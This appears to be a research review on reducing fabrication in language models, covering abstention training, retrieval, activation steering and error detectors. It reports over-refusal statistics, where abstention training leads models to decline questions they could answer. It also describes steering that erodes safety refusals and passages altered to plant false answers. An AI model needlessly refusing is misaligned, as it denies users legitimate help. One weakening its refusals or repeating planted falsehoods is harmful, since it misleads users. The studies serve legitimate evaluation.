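Training models to say "I don't know" made them refuse more harmful requests, but some other fixes for false statements make them refuse fewer. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) studied changes to a model's internal state that make its answers more truthful in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, so the aim was better answers rather than more abstentions.

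Two existing methods, ITI and TruthX, improved Llama 3 8B's truthfulness but also made it comply with more harmful requests. Mahmoud and colleagues then tried a simpler intervention. They trained a small addition to the model on wrong answers, extracted a direction that led towards false statements, and shifted the activations the opposite way. A separate safety model judged whether responses to harmful requests from AdvBench and StrongReject were unsafe.

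| Strength of the push towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA: accuracy | AdvBench: unsafe responses | StrongReject: unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unchanged model) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Every setting that raised accuracy by more than about a point also produced unsafe responses to at least a quarter of the harmful requests. The intervention clearly caused both changes, but this doesn't prove that truthfulness itself weakens safety. The direction could also contain a general readiness to answer, and a strong enough push in any direction might disrupt safety refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report testing an equally strong push in a random direction, the control that Itai and colleagues used.

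To look for an explanation, Mahmoud and colleagues examined attention heads, the components that move information between words in a text. They switched off one head at a time and calculated

influence = drop in log-probability of the wrong answer − drop in log-probability of the right answer

A positive value means the head favours the wrong answer. A similar test, with refusals and harmful responses in place of right and wrong answers, identified heads that support refusal. The two groups overlapped, and the push towards truthfulness weakened both. When the researchers suppressed 20 of the shared heads, unsafe responses increased sharply.

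That experiment shows that the shared heads help produce refusals, but not that the push towards truthfulness reduced refusals by weakening those heads. Testing that would require holding the heads steady during the push and checking whether the model still refused.

The proposed fix preserves a model's refusal behavior while the model learns something else. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features, to help separate the features tied to refusal from those tied to false answers. During fine-tuning, it then removes the part of each update that would change the refusal features.

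Mahmoud and colleagues tested the repair while fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on commonsense questions. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, raised the rate of unsafe responses on AdvBench from 0.8% to 2.9%. With the repair, the rate was 0.6%. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy on seven language tasks from 67.2% to 76.4% without the repair and to 75.1% with it.

The difference was much larger when a tenth as many harmful examples were added to the training data. The rate of unsafe responses on AdvBench was then 55% with LoRA alone and 4% with the repair. Protecting randomly chosen features instead gave 40%, so the choice of features mattered.

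The paper also reports a gain of about 19 points in average accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning, but the individual scores for ordinary fine-tuning average 68.7%, not the printed 56.2%, which reduces the gain to about 6 points. More importantly, Mahmoud and colleagues did not apply the repair to the truthfulness interventions that had weakened refusals, although that trade-off motivated the repair. It is still a promising way to preserve safety during fine-tuning.

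### Declining one subject but not its neighbours

Even if developers could separate the two kinds of refusal, they would still have to control which questions trigger them. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2025) introduces SELECT, a benchmark that measures this control using 394 harmless concepts, such as rivers, so that existing safety training doesn't affect the results. A model told to decline questions about rivers should also decline questions about the Nile, but still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general.

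Vasisht and colleagues tested five methods on six models. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o. "Neighbours" are the target concept's siblings, such as oceans, and the broader concepts above it. Preference training teaches a model to favour one response over another.

| | Target: declined | Sub-concepts: declined | Neighbours: answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction | 97.4% | 72.6% | 78.5% |
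| Llama, instruction with worked examples | 97.0% | 83.8% | 68.6% |
| Llama, activation steering | 97.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 82.2% | 76.3% | 69.6% |
| Llama, fine-tuning and preference training | 70.2% | 67.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o, instruction | 97.9% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o, instruction with worked examples | 99.7% | 79.6% | 94.6% |

No method gave precise control over which questions Llama declined. It declined between a fifth and a third of the questions about neighbouring concepts, and failed to decline at least 16% of those about sub-concepts. GPT-4o rarely declined questions about neighbouring concepts, but it failed to decline 20–31% of those about sub-concepts. Missing knowledge, such as not knowing that a particular name belongs to a river, could explain at most 35% of the failures on sub-concepts.

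Refusal rates fell least between the target concept and its sub-concepts with fine-tuning, and Vasisht and colleagues recommend it where refusals need to generalize. The smaller drop may be partly due to the training data, which included questions about sub-concepts as well as the target, while the simple instruction contained no such examples.

Combined concepts were even harder. A model that should decline questions about bodies of water in England must also decline questions about rivers in London, but still answer questions about England or about rivers in Egypt. On average, fine-tuned models answered only 47.7% of the neighbouring questions in these tests, which they should have answered. Vasisht and colleagues warn that a method meant to block questions about terrorism could lead a model to refuse questions about Islam, though they did not test sensitive subjects.

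## Retrieval: answering from fetched documents

Retrieval augmentation gives a model documents to answer from, so that it can answer correctly instead of abstaining to avoid an error. It works very well on short factual questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search can answer 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. That is close to the maximum, because an estimated 3% of the test's items contain errors. But the model now depends on search results, which may be useless, incomplete or false.

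### From question to citation

A retrieval system works in several steps, and each can introduce errors. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a system like those used in industry and sorted its errors into 16 types by the step that caused them (*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*).

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits its documents into passages. A split in the wrong place can cut off the answer. In one case, a passage began just after the sentence saying that a travel company had introduced an online booking platform, so the model replied that the documents didn't specify the platform.

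A retrieval system turns the user's question into a search query, but one query may not be enough. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of someone who asks for the specifications of the server used in a project. The project's documents may contain only the server's ID, and a system that searches once won't look that ID up in another database.

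The search step compares the query with every passage, usually by converting each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When Leung and colleagues asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the search missed the passage that gave the reason because that passage said "the country" instead of "the Philippines".

Next, a second model ranks the results and passes on only the best few. It can discard a passage the answer depends on, as happened with a question about which of two defendants had received the longer sentence. It can also keep irrelevant passages that distract the answering model. In one case, passages that mentioned New York led that model to claim that a company traded on the New York Stock Exchange, although no document named an exchange.

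The system then places the chosen passages in the model's input. Including more passages makes it more likely that the answer is there, but Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) report in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* that the extra irrelevant text lowers performance. They propose splitting up the retrieved text.

When the model writes its answer, it may misread the passages or fill gaps in them. One model, asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, replied that the company had raised nothing, because the passages covered 2018 and didn't mention fundraising. The model may also cite a page that doesn't exist, or a real page that doesn't support the claim.

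Early errors often cause later ones, so a wrong answer alone doesn't reveal which step failed. To study the model separately from the search, researchers choose the passages themselves and compare the answers.

### When the right passage is present

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* tested Qwen2.5-7B on short factual questions in Chinese. From memory, the model answered about 40% correctly. Given ten passages, one containing the answer, it got 86% right and never declined to answer. Raising the number of irrelevant passages from nine to nineteen made little difference.

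Models can still answer incorrectly when the retrieved passages contain all the information they need. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on questions with such passages, and the models answered 82–86% correctly.

Abstention training can also make a model worse at using a passage that contains the answer. With such a passage present, Qwen answered 79% of the questions correctly after R-Tuning, down from 86%. It declined 7%, but the share it got wrong stayed at 14%, so the refusals didn't reduce errors. The researchers suggest that refusal-trained models decline questions they can't answer from memory, even when the answer is in the passage.

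### When the passages are irrelevant

The same researchers then tested Qwen on questions it could usually answer from memory, giving it either no passages or ten irrelevant ones. The untrained model declined none of the questions with no passages and 35.5% with irrelevant ones. R-Tuning raised over-refusal to 10.5% with no passages and 67.8% with irrelevant ones.

Besides needlessly refusing some questions it knew, the untrained model gave wrong answers to another 50% of them when given irrelevant passages, up from 22% with no passages. R-Tuning cut that to 18%, so it mainly turned wrong answers into refusals. The model gave few right answers either way. Across all the questions, including those Qwen didn't know, R-Tuning lowered coverage from 64% to 28% and risk from 83% to 71%. The over-refusal rates alone make R-Tuning look much more harmful than it was, because the irrelevant passages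 had already eliminated most of the right answers.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports a more extreme response in a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, which covered 37 distinct questions. With no passages, it had answered 83.7% correctly. But the model was told to answer only from the passages when it had them and from its own knowledge when it didn't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the passages from that of the instruction.

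The two studies also used different kinds of passages. Qwen's passages resembled the questions in wording or meaning, which made them harder to dismiss, while Llama's were on other subjects. That may help explain why Qwen gave so many wrong answers and Llama gave none.

Such a refusal is correct if a company wants its assistant to answer only from the company's documents. But retrieval can make a general assistant less useful. Llama correctly answered that Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers when it had no passages, but replied "Not enough information" when given the passages its search returned.

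### When the passages are relevant but insufficient

A passage can be about the right subject and still lack the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause a 404 error is closely related to the question but doesn't name the laboratory.

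Joren and colleagues call passages sufficient if someone could use them to infer a plausible answer to the question. They had people label 115 question-and-passage pairs, then found a prompt that got Gemini 1.5 Pro to match 93% of those labels. This let them sort much larger question sets, including MuSiQue, where 55% of the questions came with insufficient passages.

Adding passages made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of that fall is desirable, because passages make many questions answerable. The results for the 115 hand-labelled pairs separate those questions from the rest:

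| | Sufficient: right | wrong | declined | Insufficient: right | wrong | declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

All four models abstained much more often when the passages were insufficient, so they detected the problem in many cases. But when Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered anyway, about four in five of their answers were wrong. The groups are small (63 sufficient and 52 insufficient pairs), and Claude's 3.2% is only two questions. The models date from 2024.

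Rashtchian and Juan report a larger change for Gemma, which gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. This probably overstates the harm done by the passages, because the first figure covers every question, while the second covers only those for which retrieval fell short, which may be harder.

Abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would also lose many correct answers. On the larger question sets, the leading models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Joren and colleagues think the models had learned most of those answers in training. In other cases, the model guessed a yes-or-no answer correctly or combined a fact from the passages with one learned in training.

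### When a passage supports a wrong answer

By this definition, a passage can be sufficient even if it is false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested this case with a benchmark called GRAB-RAG. For each question, Setiawan replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn became one about Anne Archer. The model received the altered passage along with four others that didn't contain the answer. In a second version, all five passages lacked the answer.

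Three open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters were told to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. They answered at most 3% of the questions when the answer was missing, but between 13.6% and 74.3% when a passage supported a wrong answer, depending on the model and the question set, averaging 41.6%. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted name or figure and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason about the passages first reduced the average share of questions they answered only slightly, to 37.8%.

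GRAB-RAG sets a demanding standard by counting any answer to a misleading passage as a failure. The instruction required the models to judge whether the passages contained enough information, and these passages did. The models also had little chance of spotting the error, since no other passage contradicted it and they answered only 12% of these questions correctly from memory. Abstaining reliably when information is missing therefore does not protect a model from wrong information, and the result shows this limit of the instruction more than a failure to follow it.

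The models abstained more on HotpotQA, whose questions often combine several facts, than on Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name often breaks the link between those facts, which makes the passage look inconsistent.

Fasolino altered one, two or all three of the passages that Llama received. The model then failed to answer correctly 36% of the questions it had got right with the original passages when one passage was altered, 54% when two were and 72% when all three were. When the procedure found nothing to alter, the figure was 0.4%, so random variation can't explain the rise.

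Much of this loss came from abstention, which rose from 31% of runs with no alterations to 63% of runs with three. The model repeated a planted falsehood in at most 24% of runs. This rate seems much better than GRAB-RAG's, but many of the questions were about famous facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and the crude edits could contradict one another. Abstention also didn't reliably show that the model had rejected the false text, because the model also declined to commit itself in 58% of the answers that repeated a planted falsehood.

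### Invented references and unsupported claims

The tests so far use short answers, but people also ask for long explanations with references. Fan and colleagues' HalluHard benchmark tests this with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims, and an automated judge looks up the sources, reading the full text where necessary.

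The judge counts a claim as a fabrication if the reference doesn't exist or has the wrong details, or if the source doesn't support the claim. For programming, the rate is the share of responses that contain an invented package, function or similar element. The table shows the rates for two models from late 2025, first without web search and then with it.

| | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming |
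|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% → 35.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 25.7% → 29.0% |

Search reduced errors in six of the eight comparisons, often by a lot. The two increases, for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and Claude on programming, are small enough to be due to chance. But search helped far less here than on SimpleQA, where almost no errors remain.

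For the research questions, the published rates also make it possible to separate invented references from real ones that don't support the claim. Since every fabricated claim has at least one of these faults, subtracting the claims with a bad reference leaves those with a good reference and no support for the claim. The results per 100 claims are:

| | Invented or incorrect reference | Real reference, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
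|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| with web search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| with web search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |

Search removed most of the bad references in both models. It also halved Claude's unsupported claims that cited real references, but left GPT-5.2's almost unchanged. Neither kind of error increased in either model, so neither model shows displacement in the strict sense.

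But the remaining errors are harder to catch. Checking only whether GPT-5.2's references were real and correctly described would catch 37% of its fabricated claims when it answered without search, but only 12% when it answered with search. For Claude, the figure falls from 46% to 24%.

Fan and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. The judge is also imperfect. It agreed with human reviewers on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two human reviewers agreed with each other on 92.5%.

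Other tests of models that search the web have similarly found that the sources they cite often don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant. But the pages supported only between 39% (GPT-5 Mini) and 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims attached to them.

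When models were allowed to search more, a smaller share of their claims was supported. As the maximum number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150, that share fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, but their scoring may exaggerate the effect. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage, so a model that cites less often as it gathers more material could lose points without making more false claims.

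Web search hasn't eliminated invented references either. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten systems. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses neither worked nor had a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, which suggests they never existed. The rate was 10.7% for two "deep research" systems, which search many times and write long reports, and 4.8% for eight ordinary models with search. But the two deep research systems differed greatly (13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's), so searching many times doesn't by itself explain the higher rate.

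### Training on imperfect passages

Including bad passages in training can help a model handle them better. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a banking model trained to respond "I don't know" to 17,795 real customer questions paired with relevant passages that didn't contain enough information to answer them. These examples made up 22% of the training data. *GRACE* (2026) creates unanswerable examples by replacing the right passage with distracting ones. It balances these with answerable examples so that the model can't earn high rewards by always answering or always abstaining.

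The results for Qwen show why the mixture of training passages matters. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* compared several mixtures. In one, every passage was irrelevant, and the model learned to answer if it knew the fact and to say "I don't know" otherwise. In another, a correct passage appeared alongside irrelevant ones, and the model learned to answer every time. A third combined the two sets. The table shows outcomes per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates.

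| | Ten irrelevant passages: right | wrong | declined | One right passage among ten: right | wrong | declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.7 | 53.0 | 36.3 | 86.3 | 13.7 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 8.3 | 20.0 | 71.7 | 79.3 | 13.7 | 7.0 |
| Irrelevant passages only | 33.3 | 24.3 | 42.3 | 64.3 | 12.7 | 23.0 |
| Right and irrelevant, always answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 | 82.0 | 18.0 | 0 |
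| Both training sets | 41.0 | 53.0 | 6.0 | 82.7 | 17.3 | 0 |

Training the model with only irrelevant passages tripled its correct answers and cut its wrong ones by more than half when the test passages were irrelevant too. But when the relevant passage was present, the model declined 23% of the questions and gave 22 fewer correct answers per 100. It had learned not to rely on passages in general, which is a clear case of displacement.

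Combining the training sets avoided most of that loss and nearly eliminated refusals. It also restored the model's ability to answer from memory despite irrelevant passages. But it didn't reduce fabrication. The model still gave 53 wrong answers per 100 questions when the passages were irrelevant, and it gave slightly more wrong answers than before when the right passage was present. No training method matched the untrained model's 86.3 right answers per 100 questions with the right passage present.

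A test limited to bad passages would have ranked the irrelevant-only mixture above the untrained model and missed its drawback. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that a model can score well on a robustness test by ignoring everything it receives, unless the test also includes correct information for the same questions.

Training a model on "I don't know" examples can also fail to teach it to abstain. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 questions from MuSiQue with their passages. They changed the target answer to "I don't know" for 400 of the questions whose passages didn't contain enough information to answer them. Abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%, and right answers fell from 28.8% to 23.0%. A similar experiment on HotpotQA also produced more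 wrong answers and fewer abstentions.

Without any "I don't know" examples in fine-tuning, the model never abstained. The examples therefore had some effect, but not enough to offset the tendency to answer that the model learned from the rest of the training. The selection procedure may also have contributed, because training was unstable and the researchers kept the version with the most right answers, which favours a model that guesses.

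### Checks on uncertainty and their costs

Joren and colleagues also built a filter that predicts wrong answers from the model's stated confidence and a label for whether the passages were sufficient. For the same number of questions answered, adding the label raised the share of correct answers by up to about 10 percentage points. The gain was smaller on harder question sets, and for Gemma on MuSiQue the label added nothing.

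A simpler signal is the similarity between the question and the passages. In *I Don't Know*, Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026) include this score in the prompt and ask the model to be honest about its certainty. Similarity can help identify irrelevant passages, but it is a weak test of whether a passage contains enough information to answer the question. A general explanation of 404 errors is very similar to the question about room 404 but doesn't contain the answer.

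Another method compares the model's uncertainty with and without the passages. The two-stage check tested on Qwen first estimates whether the model can answer from memory and whether the passages raise or lower its uncertainty. It uses these estimates to choose between answering from memory and from the passages, and considers abstaining only if neither seems reliable.

With ten irrelevant passages, the untrained model declined 77% of the questions it knew when it used an ordinary uncertainty threshold. The two-stage check reduced this to 28%, and wrong answers to those questions also fell, from 14.5% to 10.4%. For the model trained on irrelevant passages, needless refusals fell from 46% to 18%. However, the main test used only irrelevant passages, and the researchers tuned the thresholds on a separate set of questions. The method also takes much more computation because it estimates uncertainty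 from 16 sampled answers.

Setiawan tested a system that abstained when a model confidently gave one answer from memory and a different one from the passages. This cut the average answer rate for misleading passages from 41.6% to 13.3%. But when all the passages were right, the answer rate also fell, from 79.3% to 33.4%, and the system declined half of the questions the model had previously answered correctly. It removed about 68% of the answers based on misleading passages and 58% of those based on right ones, so most of the reduction came from answering less often overall rather than from detecting misleading passages.

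A more selective version used a separate model to check whether any passage contradicted the remembered answer. It let through 14.0% of answers based on misleading passages, almost as few as the first version, and kept more of the answers based on correct passages (54.7%). It still declined 31% of the questions the model had previously answered correctly, and it couldn't catch an error when the model remembered the same wrong answer that the passage supported. Setiawan treats both checks as ways to diagnose the problem, not as methods ready for use.

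When passages are insufficient, the system can also search again. Google Research describes one that keeps searching until it has enough information, which should help with questions like the one about the server. But Onweller and colleagues' results suggest that each further search may also make claims harder to match to their sources, so a developer would need to measure both effects.

A simple link check works well against invented web addresses. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and let them correct their citations. Broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models may also have cited fewer links. GPT-5.1 averaged 11 per question with the tool, compared with 46 in the main test, though the tool test used only a fifth of the questions. The tool checks only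 whether a page exists, so it would not catch a real page that fails to support the claim.

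## Activation steering: changing a model's internal state

Activation steering changes the numbers a model computes while it answers, but not the model's weights or the text it receives. A developer can set it up from a few hundred example answers, adjust its strength for each request, and switch it off at any time.

### Finding a direction and adding it

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. If the activations for invented answers differ consistently from those for true answers, a developer can measure the difference and shift the activations toward those for true answers.

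Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses a standard version of the method called contrastive activation addition. To find a direction for fabrication, Raj took 900 questions with two answers each. One answer invents something or accepts a false premise, and the other gives the facts or rejects the premise. The model processes each question once with each answer, and the researcher records the activations at one layer, at the point where the answer appears. The direction v is the average difference:

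v = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ stands for the activations with the fabricated answer to question i, hᵢ⁻ for those with the factual answer, and N for the number of questions. When the model later answers a new question, the developer adds the direction to its activations at the same layer:

x′ = x + αv

The model computes x, but its later layers receive x′. The strength α is positive to push towards fabrication and negative to push away from it. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with the fabricated answers averaging (3, 1) and the factual answers averaging (1, 2). Then v would be (2, −1), and an α of −1 would turn (3, 1) into (1, 2).

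Raj also rescales v so that the same α shifts the activations by the same amount for every behaviour at a given layer. The effect of steering also depends on the layer. For fabrication, steering worked best at layer 13 in three 32-layer models and at layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

Much of the work on steering models towards truthful answers follows Inference-Time Intervention (2023), by Kenneth Li and colleagues. Their method shifts only the attention heads whose activations best separate true statements from false ones, rather than a whole layer. It made models more accurate on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions.

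Steering can work beyond the questions used to find the direction only if fabrications on different subjects involve similar activations. Changing those activations must also change the answer, and a difference in activations between fabricated and accurate answers doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Does fabrication have one internal sign?

In 2025, researchers reported that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers could predict whether it would fabricate. They found these "hallucination neurons" using general trivia questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested whether the neurons found in one subject area also predict errors in another.

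They gave five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of six fields. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the size of its effect on the layer's output. They then trained classifiers to predict wrong answers from these scores, with a penalty that forced each classifier to rely on few neurons, and tested each one on all six fields. The table shows how often a classifier rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, averaged over the models. Guessing would give 50%.

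| Classifier trained on | Same field | Average of the other five | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 86% | 59% | 63% (moral judgments) |
| Law | 80% | 57% | 70% (science) |
| Finance | 81% | 56% | 60% (moral judgments) |
| Science | 80% | 58% | 72% (law) |
| Moral judgments | 85% | 57% | 62% (finance) |
| Computer code | 59% | 51% | 54% (science) |

Overall, the classifiers scored 78% in the field they were trained on and 56% in other fields. Some did worse than guessing. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored only 21% on moral judgments, so the neurons associated with errors in code were associated with correct answers to moral questions.

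Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different neurons. But their fields also differ in format, and they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. The finance task was to judge the sentiment of a sentence, and the code task was to spot a security flaw. Few people would call a mistake on either task a fabrication. When a task has only two possible answers and most of a model's errors are the same answer, a classifier can predict errors just by detecting which answer the model gave. That shortcut would fail on another task, or even give reversed predictions. The law and science sets are both multiple-choice, so format could also explain the partial transfer between them, which the paper attributes to shared logical reasoning.

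A detector can also appear general when it is only recognizing the task. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined results on RAGTruth, a set of answers to questions, summaries, and texts written from structured data, all generated by models and checked by people against source documents. Llama 2 7B fabricated information in 86% of the texts written from data, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

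The researchers wrote a rule that flagged every text written from data and nothing else. It ranked fabricated outputs above sound ones 71% of the time, while published detectors that use internal activations scored between 70% and 75%. When the researchers tested one version of the best detector on each task separately, it scored only 64% on answers, 58% on summaries and 40% on texts written from data. A simple probe identified the data task perfectly from the activations, so a detector could easily have learned to do the same.

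Dubanowska and colleagues applied five detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth to SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia passages, and all five scored between 48% and 55%. This is stronger evidence against a general detector than the study of neurons, because the outputs in RAGTruth are fabrications in the ordinary sense and one of its tasks is also question answering. However, the figures come from an older model, and the researchers chose the layers and settings that had worked best on RAGTruth.

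Probes do tolerate smaller changes, such as a different style of prompt. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) extended earlier work by Simhi's group on errors that models make despite having stored the correct answer. They trained probes to detect these errors under one style of prompt, such as an instruction to be truthful, and tested them under others, such as a request from an invented persona. Accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. All the questions were short trivia, so a probe that works across prompt styles may still fail on a new kind of task.

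Some errors may have no distinctive sign in a model's internal state. The model may have learned a misleading association, such as one between a type of surname and a nationality, and answer from it with full confidence. In controlled experiments, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that probes of the internal state often missed fabrications caused by such associations, and that the fabrications persisted after the researchers fine-tuned the model to refuse.

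### Looking for instability instead

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, accept that ordinary probes transfer badly and propose detecting hallucination by how much a probe's score varies between replies. After the model answers, they ask it a series of follow-up questions. They expect the model to contradict itself more often if it invented the answer, which would make the score vary more.

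Their measure, SpikeScore, uses a probe trained on one dataset. The probe gives a score S to the original answer and to each of 19 further replies, and SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in that series:

SpikeScore = largest value of |S(k+1) − 2S(k) + S(k−1)|

Three successive scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give |0.3 − 2 × 0.9 + 0.2| = 1.3, while a steady rise from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6 gives zero. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these results, so a probe whose scores are all too high by the same amount on a new subject could still be useful.

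The researchers used six datasets covering trivia, common sense, reading, conversation and mathematics. They trained the probe on one dataset, tested it on a mixture of the other five, and repeated this for each dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average SpikeScore was more than twice as high after a wrong answer as after a right one, whichever dataset they trained on. Deng and colleagues also report that, across four models, their method detected wrong answers on unfamiliar subjects better than existing methods did, including some designed to generalize.

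This is the best evidence that some internal sign of error carries over between subjects. But the scores also varied much more after wrong answers, so the averages don't show how many individual answers a threshold would sort correctly. The method is also slow because it needs 19 extra replies to check one answer. It is of little use for steering, because the sign appears only after the model has answered.

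### Detecting an error and correcting it

Even when a probe detects errors well, changing the signal it detects may not prevent them, just as lowering a patient's temperature doesn't cure an infection. The signal may accompany the errors without causing them.

Vaddi and Vaddi tested this by switching off the neurons that best predicted errors in each field. They used three models and 200 new questions per field. The error rate changed by about 0.2 percentage points, which is well within chance variation. Tripling the neurons' activations had no clear effect either. The neurons seem to predict errors rather than cause them, although so few neurons might also have an effect too small to detect.

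Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for steering in *Detection Without Correction*. They put 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained probes to separate right answers from wrong ones. They then steered each model forwards and backwards along its probe's direction, at three strengths each way. None of the 42 combinations of model and steering setting corrected a single wrong answer.

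In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probes ranked wrong answers above right ones 66–73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The probability the models assigned to their own answers was a better guide, at 71–76%. Roy and colleagues suggest that the probes' advantage is speed, because they can flag a question before the model has written anything. A product could then abstain or search for documents.

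The failure to correct any answers isn't conclusive. The researchers added the direction at only one layer and only once, just before the answer began. Most of the models were also small and weak. The 160-million-parameter model got fewer than 10% of the questions right, so it probably lacked most of the facts that steering was supposed to bring out. A result of exactly zero is also odd, because a disturbance large enough to change many answers should make a few of them right by chance. The added direction may have been too weak to change the answers or so strong that it garbled them, and we can't tell which from the correction rate alone.

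*HACK* is a fairer test because it separates facts the model has from facts it lacks. For three models, Simhi and colleagues sorted facts into known and missing with the six-answer test from their earlier study. They then used prompts that led the models to get known facts wrong. They steered the 48 attention heads that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using a separate direction for each kind of error. The table shows the results for prompts that resemble ordinary requests.

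| | Missing facts: errors corrected | Known facts: errors corrected | Known facts: right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Gemma 2 9B | 4.7% | 21.2% | 98.9% |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% | 15.8% | 97.0% |
| TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | 6.3% | 18.5% | 97.4% |
| Natural Questions, Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 13.4% | 95.8% |
| Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 19.0% | 93.3% |
| Natural Questions, Mistral 7B | 5.3% | 23.2% | 95.9% |

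Across all prompt types, steering corrected 7–23% of errors on known facts and 2–7% of errors on missing facts. So steering can correct some errors, contrary to what Roy and colleagues' result might suggest, but mainly when the model already has the answer. Steering has no obvious advantage over simply telling the model to be accurate, which Simhi's earlier study tested, although the two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison.

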